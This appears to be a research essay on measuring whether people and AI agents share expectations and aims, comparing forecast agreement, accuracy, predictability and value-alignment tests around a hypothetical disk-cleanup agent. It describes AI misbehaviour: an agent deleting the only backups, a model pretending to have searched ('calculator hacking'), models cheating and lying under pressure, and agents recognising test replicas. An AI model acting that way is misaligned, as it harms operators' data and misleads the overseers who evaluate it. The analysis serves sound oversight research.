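*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* recommends that regulators give behavioural tests of deception priority over tests of self-knowledge, which memorisation confounds. But even an assessor who drops awareness altogether and looks only at behaviour, as Dekker and Hollnagel might prefer, has to know whether the agent behaves well on the replica because it recognises the replica. She can investigate that specific ability without supposing that the agent has an overall amount of situational awareness.

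This objection weakens projection congruence most where it depends on comparing a person's awareness with an agent's. Meertens, Lee and Deroy consider comparisons between artificial systems and living organisms the hardest, and leave open how to make them. The engineer and her agent may need different abilities, since the agent can reread its transcript and she has to remember. An assessor therefore has no good basis for saying that the two are equally aware of the server.

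She can still ask both of them how likely the disk is to be over 90% full tomorrow and compare their answers. This requires a shared question and honest answers, but no theory of awareness. It would measure the predictive half of projection congruence. A separate measure would be needed for how much weight each of them gives to uptime or lost data.

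## Agreement, accuracy and predictability as three separate measurements

Suppose that before the disk-space job starts, the engineer and her agent each write down how they expect it to end. How closely their answers match is their forecast agreement, the predictive half of projection congruence. Forecast agreement is easy to confuse with two other measurements, accuracy and predictability.

| Measurement | What the assessor compares | What she needs |
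|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The agent's forecast with the person's | Two forecasts of the same outcomes |
| Accuracy | A forecast with what happens | The outcome |
| Predictability | The person's forecast of the agent's behaviour with what the agent does | A record of the agent's actions |

Agreement, accuracy and predictability can vary independently. If the engineer and the agent both expect a database restart to take two seconds and it takes two minutes, they agree but are both wrong. If she knows from experience that the agent always underestimates restart times, she will disagree with its estimate but predict its behaviour very well.

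### Two forecasts of the disk-space job

Suppose the job can end in one of three ways, and the two give these probabilities:

| Outcome | Engineer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Space freed, backups kept | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Space freed, backups deleted | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Job failed | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The simplest measure of the gap is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. With $p$ for the engineer's probabilities and $q$ for the agent's,

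$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k| = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.40 + 0.50 + 0.10) = 0.50.$$

The total variation distance between two forecasts runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no outcome in common. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two forecasts assign to any event. Here the gap is largest for the deletion of the backups.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each forecast with their average, $m = (0.50, 0.35, 0.15)$:

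$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k} \approx 0.21 \text{ bits}.$$

Suppose someone tosses a coin to pick one of the two forecasts, then draws an outcome from it. Learning the outcome gives you, on average, 0.21 bits of information about which forecast they picked, out of the one bit you would need to be certain.

The choice between total variation distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence matters most for rare disasters. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of losing data at 1% and the agent puts it at 11%. The total variation distance is 0.10, the same as if they had said 45% and 55%. But the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about five times as large in the first case, which seems right for a company worried about its only backup. Both measures compare whole distributions, as Lou and colleagues ask, though neither accounts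 for how much anyone would mind losing the backups.

Both also ignore what happens. For accuracy, the assessor can use the Brier score, here summed over the three outcomes:

$$B(p) = \sum_k (p_k - o_k)^2,$$

where $o_k$ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. If the backups are deleted, the engineer scores $0.49 + 0.81 + 0.04 = 1.34$ and the agent scores $0.09 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.26$. The disagreement then came from the engineer's error, because she was too confident that the backups would survive. If they do survive, she scores 0.14 and the agent scores 0.86, so the same disagreement came from the agent's error.

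One job is weak evidence, since events with a 10% chance do happen. An assessor could run 20 copies of the agent on replicas of the server, and if about 12 of them delete the backups, the agent's 0.60 was a good forecast. Before running them, she can calculate how much the engineer's and the agent's scores should differ, but not whose will be worse. The squared differences between the two forecasts add up to 0.42, so if either forecast gives the true probabilities, the other's Brier score will be worse by 0.42 on average.

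Because the agent itself does the deleting, its 0.60 is partly a forecast of its own behaviour, and it can make that forecast come true. An agent that predicts it will destroy the backups and then destroys them gets an excellent Brier score. Assessors should therefore score questions about the agent's own actions separately from questions about other events, such as tomorrow's customer traffic.

### Agreement through chance and through shared errors

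Now suppose that two forecasters answer many yes-or-no questions about the server. Each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$$

of them. An assessor might take 82% as a sign that they think alike, when all they share is being usually right. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, gives the figure for two independent observers with 95% accuracy, who agree 90.5% of the time. Raw agreement rises as both parties improve, even if they have nothing else in common.

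Researchers often correct for chance with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed rate of agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. In its usual form, chance depends on how often each party gives each answer. If half the correct answers are "yes", our two forecasters each say "yes" half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is $(0.82 - 0.50)/0.50 = 0.64$. That looks substantial, but it still reflects only the fact that both of them know a lot about servers.

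Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, changed what goes into the formula. Their measure, error consistency, records only whether each answer was right or wrong, and calculates chance agreement from the two accuracies:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1 - p_i)(1 - p_j).$$

For our forecasters this is 0.82, so their error consistency is 0. If they had agreed on 91% of the questions with the same accuracies, it would be 0.50, and the assessor would know that they tend to get the same questions wrong.

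Geirhos and his co-authors measured error consistency among people and 16 image-recognition networks that had classified the same pictures. People's errors overlapped with one another's well beyond chance, and the networks' errors overlapped with one another's even more. But error consistency between networks and people was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. These are old vision networks, so the results are weak evidence about today's agents, but the method would work on any set of questions that a person and an agent both answer.

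Error consistency also has limits. Two systems can make identical errors by different methods, just as two sorting algorithms can produce the same list. Error consistency between pairs of people also varies widely, from 0.15 to 0.81 in *More Accurate, Less Human*, so a single engineer is a noisy standard for an agent to match. And when there are more than two possible answers, error consistency counts two different mistakes as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares similarity measures on whether they adjust for accuracy, distinguish between different mistakes and use the models' probabilities. An assessor would want a measure that does all three for the three-way disk-space forecast.

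If the engineer and the agent make different mistakes, each can catch some of the other's, so it isn't obvious that she should want a high score. High error consistency suggests that their agreement provides little assurance. This is a concern when one AI model checks another, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to give the same wrong answers, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. An engineer who uses a model similar to her agent to help with her own forecast may agree with the agent more without having checked anything independently.

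### What human teams count as shared awareness

Researchers studying human teams faced this problem when they scored two people's answers to the same freeze-probe questions. *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams* (Saner, Bolstad and colleagues, 2009) starts from a scheme by Jones and Endsley with four cases: both people are right, only one is right, both are wrong in different ways, or both are wrong in the same way. Jones and Endsley call the last case inaccurate but shared awareness. Saner and her colleagues count awareness as shared only when it is also accurate.

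They also penalise false beliefs. Suppose there are seven facts to know about a rescue operation. Someone who reports five of them and two falsehoods has the right number of beliefs but is missing two facts. If her colleague believes one of the same falsehoods, a simple count of the beliefs they share goes up.

*Accuracy and Similarity of Team Situation Awareness in Simulated Air Combat* (Mansikka, Harris and Virtanen, 2023) reports separate scores for accuracy and similarity. Sixteen Finnish fighter pilots flew simulated missions in teams of four. During the debriefing, they stopped the replay at moments when one side had fired at the other, and rated how accurate their awareness had been and how similar it was to their teammates', on scales from 1 to 3. Across 58 such engagements, both scores were higher when the team succeeded.

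This is weaker support for agreement than it may seem. Accurate pilots are automatically similar, so the result doesn't show that similarity helps beyond accuracy. The pilots also rated themselves after the mission, with the true positions on the screen, using a scale that asked whether inaccuracies had harmed their decisions. A pilot who remembered being shot down would probably answer that differently. Mansikka et al. also point out that SAGAT estimates team awareness from the overlap of correct answers. The earlier finding that shared SAGAT scores predict team performance therefore gives no reason to value agreement on a mistake.

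### The mission computer that was always right

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) used agreement between a person and an AI as a measure of shared awareness, though they call it crude. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe or abort. Each participant saw six charts of a proposed trajectory and made an initial decision, then saw the recommendation of a "mission computer" (a script with fixed answers) and made a final decision.

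Before the charts, some participants also got background information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry. The experiment had two phases of 90 people, with ten landings per person. In the first phase, the computer's recommendation was always correct.

Participants without context initially agreed with the computer on 60–85% of the landings, and those with context on 80–95%. After they saw its recommendation, average agreement was around 90% with or without context. The people without context had mostly changed their minds to match the computer, so the final figure alone doesn't show that all the groups understood the situation equally well.

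The initial figures don't separate agreement from accuracy, because the computer was never wrong and agreeing with it always meant being correct. Srivastava and her co-authors acknowledge that this design "conflates team agreement with task performance". A participant who understood the mission and one who guessed well would get the same agreement score. The context groups were also told whether the computer judged conditions to be risky before they looked at the trajectory. That judgement was always correct too, so some of the rise in agreement may have come from this hint.

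In the second phase, the computer's recommendation was right only 60% of the time and failed in particular weather, so agreement and correctness could now differ. A perfect participant would agree with the computer on exactly the 60% of landings where it was right. Initial agreement was 60–75% without context and 55–70% with it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Even an agreement rate of exactly 60% would not show that participants were making good decisions. A participant who agreed at random on 60% of the landings would match the ideal rate but make the right decision only $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of the time. Agreement on the landings where the computer was wrong is more informative. On those landings, final agreement fell significantly, towards 40%, as participants got more context, but people who had the information to see that the computer was wrong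 still often agreed with it.

### Predicting what the agent will do

To measure predictability, the assessor checks the engineer's forecast against what the agent does, without using the agent's own forecast. In the post *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposes a formal version called a prediction evaluation. His example is a regulator who must decide whether a developer may release a model. The developer submits its test results, and the regulator writes new tests of the same general kind. The developer reads a detailed description of the new tests and, without running the model, predicts whether the model will succeed at each one. The regulator then runs the tests and grades the predictions. If the developer does little better than chance, it probably doesn't know how its test results carry over to new situations, and the regulator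 has reason to ask for more testing or to block the release.

Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size. He notes that underestimating a danger may do more harm than overestimating it, but that a regulator who penalises only underestimates would encourage developers to exaggerate. He doubts that the exercise is always worthwhile, since a developer could run more tests instead.

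*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) shows why a control group matters. It tested 15 methods of predicting how models behave on nine evaluations, which covered behaviours such as giving in to a user's pushback, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. Each method's score was the correlation between the predicted and measured rates of the behaviour across conditions.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
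|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" with the same questions | 0.28 |
| A different model, shown the target's record | 0.28 |
| The average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The best predictor was the average behaviour of other models, which uses no information about the target model. An engineer who predicts her agent well may therefore know only how agents usually behave. The average predicted poorly where models differ most. On two tests of whether agents break the policies they are supposed to follow, it correlated with the target's behaviour at −0.09 and 0.38. Those tests are the most similar in the set to the disk-space job, and none of the 15 methods did well on both.

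People don't seem to be especially good at this either. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had expert forecasters predict benchmark scores from descriptions of the experiments. The forecasters were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 13.6 for GPT-5. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people predicted a chatbot's traits from its instructions. Their guesses correlated with the measured traits but were too optimistic, and they underestimated how sycophantic the chatbot would be. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar bias in models, which reported lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

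Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether a model's explanations help others predict its answers. They showed people a model's answer to a question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and asked how it would answer the same question about a sports car. They told participants to predict the model's answer rather than give their own, which keeps predictability separate from agreement. Both people and AI judges predicted more accurately when they saw the explanations. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker AI judge and about 15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) likewise found that the best models' explanations corrected about a third of other models' wrong predictions.

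*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports less encouraging results for unusual behaviour and mistakes, which engineers most need to foresee. The models' ordinary explanations did not help predict them. Training the models to explain themselves produced confident, specific claims that were often wrong. These claims helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

A model's written reasoning may contain more information than readers can extract. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a copy of a small reasoning model to read one run and predict how often the original would repeat its answer, or which parts of the prompt the answer depended on. The trained copy predicted more accurately than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did from the same text. An engineer with such a forecaster might predict her agent's behavior well without understanding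 the agent any better.

The most realistic test comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies as a forecast. For GPT-5.4 they fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the data from real use. (Chan's rules would forbid much of this, because the forecasters ran the model. It tests whether a sample represents real use more than whether anyone understands the model.)

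Across several releases, the method predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those categories, the method was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%. But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Its worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, so tests that run an agent on a replica could also be inaccurate.

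### Whether predictability is better evidence than agreement

Predictability has clear advantages for assessing alignment. The assessor checks the engineer's predictions against the agent's actions, so the assessor doesn't have to trust the agent's account of what it expects. The engineer also can't earn a good score just by sharing the agent's mistakes about the server. If both wrongly believe that a second backup exists, they agree perfectly, but she may still be surprised by what the agent does next.

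A predictable agent may still behave badly. An agent that deletes the backups every time is as easy to predict as one that never does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats predictability and safety as separate dimensions of reliability for a related reason, although it defines predictability differently, as whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail.

This objection shows that a predictability score is not an alignment score, but the score can still be useful. An engineer who correctly expects the agent to delete the backups can remove its permission to do so. If she correctly expects it to keep them, across servers chosen to tempt it into deleting them, she has some evidence of good behaviour under those conditions. That evidence depends on both what she predicted and how often she was right. If she can't predict the agent, she has no basis for concluding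 that it will delete the backups or that it will keep them.

Predictability is harder to measure for rare harms, because a forecaster can be right almost every time and still miss all of them. Suppose an agent deletes the only backup in 1 job out of 100. Someone who always predicts that the backup will survive is right 99% of the time but misses every deletion. Assessors therefore need both recall, the share of harmful actions that the forecaster warned about, and precision, the share of warnings that were justified. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) uses these measures to score AI forecasts of what an agent's actions will cause. It also found that giving such forecasts more control over an agent did not steadily make the agent safer and could stop it from finishing its work. Even good recall covers only harms that occur in testing. Williams and colleagues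 note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

Agreement still has one advantage, since the assessor can measure it before the job starts. The agent's forecast may also help the engineer predict its actions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from some of their responses and used those beliefs to predict other responses. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80–95% of the time, while less capable models were much harder to predict.

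For that purpose, though, the engineer needs the agent's forecast more than its distance from her own. If she had also written 0.60 for deletion, they would have agreed much more closely, but the backups would have been in just as much danger.

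## Whether shared expectations show shared aims

An agent can forecast the loss of the backups accurately and not mind it. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, keeps these two things apart. A choice depends on what someone believes will happen and on how much they want each possible result. In the standard model, a decision maker picks the action $a$ with the highest expected value,

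$$EU(a) = \sum_k P(k \mid a)\, U(k),$$

where $P(k \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $k$ if she takes that action, and $U(k)$ is how much she values the outcome. Forecast agreement compares only the probabilities.

### The same forecasts and different choices

Suppose that, to free disk space, the agent can either delete everything old or first check which folders hold backups. The engineer and the agent expect the same outcomes from each plan, but they value those outcomes differently.

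| Outcome | Chance if the agent deletes everything old | Chance if it checks backups first | Value to the engineer | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space freed, backups kept | 0.30 | 0.75 | 10 | 10 |
| Space freed, backups deleted | 0.60 | 0.05 | −20 | 10 |
| Job failed | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

For the engineer, deleting everything is worth $3 - 12 + 0 = -9$ and checking first is worth $7.5 - 1 + 0 = 6.5$. For the agent, the same plans are worth $3 + 6 + 0 = 9$ and $7.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 8$. She would check the backups and the agent would delete everything, although any measure of the distance between their forecasts is zero. The agent's choice doesn't require ill will. It aims to free space, and checking first fails to do that twice as often as deleting everything.

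Different values can also lead to the same choice. If the agent values the loss of the backups at $v$, deleting everything is worth $3 + 0.6v$ and checking is worth $7.5 + 0.05v$, so it prefers checking until $v$ reaches about 8.2. An agent with $v = 8$ checks the backups, as the engineer would, even though it considers losing the only copy of the customer records nearly as good as keeping it.

Another agent shares the engineer's values exactly but wrongly believes that the cleanup command skips backup folders. It forecasts probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 for the three outcomes of deleting everything. It therefore values that plan at 7.5 and checking at 6.5, so it deletes everything too. Its forecast for the plan is far from the engineer's (a total variation distance of 0.55), even though they want the same things. An assessor who relied on forecast agreement would worry about this agent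 and trust the one that doesn't care about the backups.

The two agents do the same damage but need different remedies. Once the engineer explains how the cleanup command works, the mistaken agent will work out that its plan is worth −9 and drop it. The explanation will not change the indifferent agent's plan, because that agent already knows how the command works.

### What the agent expects itself to do

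There is a good reply to this objection. The forecasts in the table are conditional, since they describe what would happen if the agent followed a given plan. A forecast of how the job will actually end is unconditional, and it also depends on which plan the agent will choose:

$$P(k) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, P(k \mid a).$$

Here $\pi(a)$, the agent's policy, is the probability that it chooses plan $a$. The agent's original forecast for the job was 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, which matches the column for deleting everything old, so it was certain that it would choose that plan. The engineer's forecast was 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, which is roughly what she would get by giving the agent a 90% chance of checking first. They largely agreed about what each plan would cause but disagreed about which plan the agent would choose.

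An agent's forecast of its own behavior therefore carries information about its aims. If this agent picks the plan it values most, and values success at 10 and failure at 0, then its forecast shows that it puts the loss of the backups at more than 8.2.

The engineer learns about the agent's aims from what it forecasts, not from whether she agrees with the forecast. She should compare what the agent expects to do with what she would want it to do.

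Even then, expecting a result differs from aiming at it. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) defines a system's alignment target as the distribution of futures it aims to create. The disk-space agent expects to fail one time in ten, but it isn't trying to fail. A saboteur that wanted only to destroy the backups would also choose to delete everything, and would give the same forecast as the agent that only wants free space. The reply also assumes that agents can predict their own behavior, but the models Blandfort and Pawar tested did this badly.

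Shared understanding may help indirectly, by making human values easier for an agent to learn. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) compared agents' judgements of how similar pairs of things are with people's judgements. Agents whose judgements were closer to people's learned human values better, earning more reward and taking fewer immoral actions while learning. An agent that sees a backup folder as the engineer does would still have to be taught the engineer's values.

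Lou and colleagues have a more direct answer to the objection, because projection congruence also covers how objectives are weighted. The objection therefore rules out forecast agreement as a measure of shared aims, but not projection congruence. It also shows that judgments about shared aims must depend mainly on comparing values, for which there is still no metric. Any eventual score should report forecasts and values separately. If it averaged them, the indifferent agent's perfect forecasts would partly make up for its disregard for the backups.

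### Inferring aims from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot settle what an agent wants, so we cannot compare values just by watching what it does. Their paper is about machines inferring what people want, but the argument applies equally to people inferring what a machine wants.

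"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" splits a decision maker into a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour. An observer can see only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. If an agent deletes the backups on every server, it may want free space and plan well. It may want nothing and follow a fixed routine. Or it may want to protect the backups but always pick the worst action for doing so.

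Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so watching for longer doesn't help. This differs from a more familiar problem, in which several reward functions explain what a rational agent did in one setting and an observer can narrow them down by testing the agent in other settings.

Scientists often choose between explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that this fails too. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. Then

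$$(-p)(-R) = p(R),$$

so a competent agent that wants the backups gone behaves exactly like a perverse one that wants them kept. Two minus signs hardly lengthen the program. Absurd explanations such as the fixed routine are among the simplest of all, since they need little beyond a description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex, because it has to spell out the decision maker's particular biases and mistakes.

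People constantly judge one another's aims, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which they didn't get from observation. Someone assessing an agent needs a similar assumption, probably that the agent is fairly good at getting what it wants. Few people would object to that for a capable coding agent. But the assessor can't fully check it, because they can treat the agent's record of freeing disk space as proof of competence only if they already assume it was trying to do that.

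The assumption also fails when an agent makes an honest mistake, as the agent that misunderstood the cleanup command did. If its conditional forecasts show that it expected the command to spare the backups, the assessor need not assume that it wanted them deleted.

### Testing values with questions

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, assume that an agent is rational and ask how short a test of its values could be. They have in mind something like a driving test, which a person could give to any robot. A robot passes if letting it act costs the person little by her own standards:

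$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the best result she could get under her own reward function $R$, $V^{\pi'}_R$ is the result she gets from the robot's policy, and $\epsilon$ is the loss she will tolerate. Brown and colleagues also assume that her reward and the robot's are weighted sums of the same features. Each choice the robot should share with her then becomes an inequality that its weights must satisfy.

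The disk-space plans give one such inequality. Subtracting the chances under deletion from the chances under checking leaves 0.45, −0.55 and 0.10, so an agent that values the three outcomes at $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ will check the backups if

$$0.45\,w_1 - 0.55\,w_2 + 0.10\,w_3 > 0.$$

The engineer's values give 15.5, while the indifferent agent's give −1. The agent that puts the loss of the backups at 8 barely passes, with 0.1. On a server where checking first succeeded only 40% of the time and failed 55% of the time, this agent would fail by deleting everything, whereas the engineer would still check.

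A full test needs enough situations to rule out agents like that one, but many of the inequalities are redundant. Brown and colleagues built a small grid world in which a robot has to reach a goal without entering the water. Two questions were enough to verify any rational robot. One asked whether it preferred going to the goal to crossing more land, and the other asked whether it preferred crossing land to crossing water.

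Another experiment used a driving simulation, in which the test had to be built from someone's preferences between pairs of manoeuvres. When a simulated person supplied the preferences, the best tests separated aligned from misaligned robots perfectly, one of them with only six questions. Accuracy was 72% in a pilot study with real people, which is far too low for an agent with access to the only copy of a company's records.

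How much a tester can prove depends on her access to the robot. If she can build any environment and see everything the robot would do there, she needs only two environments to verify approximate alignment across an infinite family of others with the same reward function. If she can only watch a black-box robot act, no number of observations can prove exact alignment, because a robot that sometimes misbehaves may not do so while she is watching. For example, an agent that deletes the backups in 1 run out of 100 has an 82% chance of getting through 20 runs without doing so.

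Coding agents are closer to the black box. Nobody has a short list of the features that determine their choices, or a guarantee that those choices follow from fixed weights on those features. Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption, though they note that newer robots can detect when they lack a feature and ask about it. If an agent doesn't distinguish an only copy from a spare, no weighting of the features it does distinguish will capture the engineer's concern.

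An assessor could use this idea without knowing the agent's features, by stating the chances herself and asking the agent to choose. She could ask whether it would abandon the job or accept a plan that is certain to free the space but has a chance $x$ of destroying the backups. The engineer values the two options equally when $10(1-x) - 20x = 0$, so she abandons the job if the risk exceeds one in three, while the agent that is indifferent to the backups never does. These thresholds are comparable, unlike the raw values, because doubling all of the agent's values would change none of its choices.

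### Matching weights or matching choices

An assessor has to decide whether to compare the weights or the choices. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found that definitions of value alignment vary widely and often lack depth. They place Julie Shah and Lindsay Sanneman, who also wrote the framework for explainable AI, among those who treat value alignment as coordinating objective functions.

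Sanneman and Shah (2021) argue in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* that a person can teach an agent more efficiently if she can see where it has misunderstood her reward function. In later work they distinguish feature alignment, which is whether two parties care about the same features to the same degree, from policy alignment, which is whether their reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

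An agent can have high policy alignment and low feature alignment, or the reverse. The agent that values losing the backups at 8 has good policy alignment with the engineer on the original server but very poor feature alignment. It has excellent feature alignment with an agent that values the loss at 9, but the two choose opposite plans. Policy alignment matters more for the job at hand, while feature alignment is a better guide to jobs the assessor hasn't tested, provided she can measure it.

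*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) compares a person's ranking of behaviours with the ranking that a reward function implies. The engineer and the agent with $v = 8$ choose the same plan, but the engineer ranks a failed job above lost backups and the agent ranks it below. Comparing their rankings of the three outcomes reveals this difference. The metric is designed for people who write reward functions. A language model has no such function for the engineer to inspect, so she would have to ask it for a ranking, and models' stated values don't always match the actions they choose.

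### When people judge the match

A user could report directly whether an agent seems to share her values. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for this purpose. In the paper's example, an assistant refuses a student's request for an extension after a family emergency because its user has refused such requests before. The user would have granted this one, so the assistant misjudged her values even though it had the right information and precedents.

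Hegemann and colleagues collected 1,429 items from earlier questionnaires and used experts and several hundred online participants to cut them to 13. Eight items measure value understanding, such as whether the agent "knows why I prefer a certain action". Five measure value manifestation, such as whether the agent led the user away from what she wanted. Both sets are internally consistent, with reliabilities of about 0.9.

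In a test of whether the scale responds to real differences, some people saw a self-driving car either wait for a gap in traffic or make a risky turn. Others saw a travel agent plan a budget trip either to London, England, or, by mistake, to London, Ontario. The better agents scored 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations higher on value manifestation, but only 0.2 to 0.5 higher on value understanding.

In the Ontario case, aims are hard to separate from beliefs. The agent ignored the user's budget, which looks like a failure to weigh her priorities, but it also had the wrong city, which is a mistake of fact. Both errors lower the score. Value manifestation also correlated at 0.67 with how reliable and competent people thought the system was. A low score may therefore mean that an agent has the wrong aims or that it is incompetent, and the engineer would need to find out which.

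Hegemann and colleagues say the scale measures perceived alignment, because users can't see a system's internal objectives. They warn that a system trained to raise its score may learn to appear understanding. An engineer whose backups survived by luck would presumably also rate the agent well.

### When matching values helps a team

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested what happens when a robot adopts a person's values. In a simulated mission, 24 students searched 40 sites for threats. At each site, a drone reported the threat level and a robotic adviser recommended whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. The vehicle protected the searcher but took about 15 seconds to deploy. The adviser and the participant had the same threat report but could still disagree, because they might weigh health against time differently.

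Every participant completed three missions. In one, the adviser kept its own weights and assumed the participant shared them. In another, it learned the participant's weights from their choices but still used its own to make recommendations. In the third, it adopted the weights it had learned.

| Adviser | Average trust (0 to 1) | Recommendations followed, out of 40 | Team performance (0 to 100) |
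|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its own weights | 0.42 | 28.2 | 45.9 |
| Learned the person's weights but did not use them to advise | 0.45 | 28.7 | 49.1 |
| Adopted the person's weights | 0.65 | 35.6 | 51.6 |

Trust and agreement rose substantially when the adviser adopted the person's weights. The differences in performance were not statistically significant, even though the experimenters scored each mission by the participant's own stated priorities. Participants still felt they had done better. Bhat and colleagues suggest that people had enough information to decide well whatever the adviser recommended.

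This shows that agreement can change even when nobody's knowledge of the facts does. It probably understates how much values matter for an agent like the one on the server, because the participants made every final decision and could ignore advice they disliked, whereas that agent issues its own commands without a person to reject them.

Bhat and colleagues also varied how common threats were in simulations. Mismatched values damaged trust when threats were common, but made little difference when they were rare. Assessors can expect a similar pattern in their tests. If neither plan puts the backups at much risk, the engineer and the indifferent agent will choose the same one. A test of values therefore needs situations in which acting on the engineer's priorities would set back the agent's own aims.

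### What the agreement theorems assume

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with the same prior beliefs must agree if their current estimates are common knowledge between them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later showed that two rational people with the same priors can bring their estimates within $\epsilon$ of each other, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, by exchanging on the order of $1/(\delta\epsilon^2)$ messages, however complicated the subject is.

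Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, points out that people and AI systems can't be expected to start with the same priors, and drops that assumption. He considers $N$ agents and $M$ tasks, where each task has an objective that gives every possible state a score between 0 and 1. The agents exchange messages until their expectations of each score are within $\epsilon$. For one task and two agents, this takes at most on the order of

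$$D + \frac{1}{\epsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages, where $D$ is the number of possible states. A server described by just 30 yes-or-no facts has $2^{30}$ states, or about a billion. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which means that no cleverer protocol can avoid the difficulty as the number of tasks or agents grows exponentially. Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages do much worse.

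Nayebi treats this as an analysis of alignment, and it does cover one part of alignment, which is finding out what someone wants. But both parties estimate the same objective, and he assumes that they are motivated to cooperate. If the objective is the engineer's own rating of how the job turned out, the agent could learn to predict that rating to two decimal places without caring whether it is high or low.

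Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace perfect rationality with a condition that an ordinary machine learning model can meet. For example, a doctor and a model might see different information about each day's patient and take turns stating a prediction. On the days when the doctor says 40% and the model answers 60%, the predicted event must happen about 60% of the time, and the doctor must meet the matching condition. Collina and colleagues prove that over enough days, the two will come within $\epsilon$ of each other on a fraction $1 - \delta$ of the days, after at most $1/(\epsilon^2\delta)$ rounds. With both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ set to 0.1, that is at most 1,000 rounds. The doctor's and model's final predictions are also more accurate than either party's first ones.

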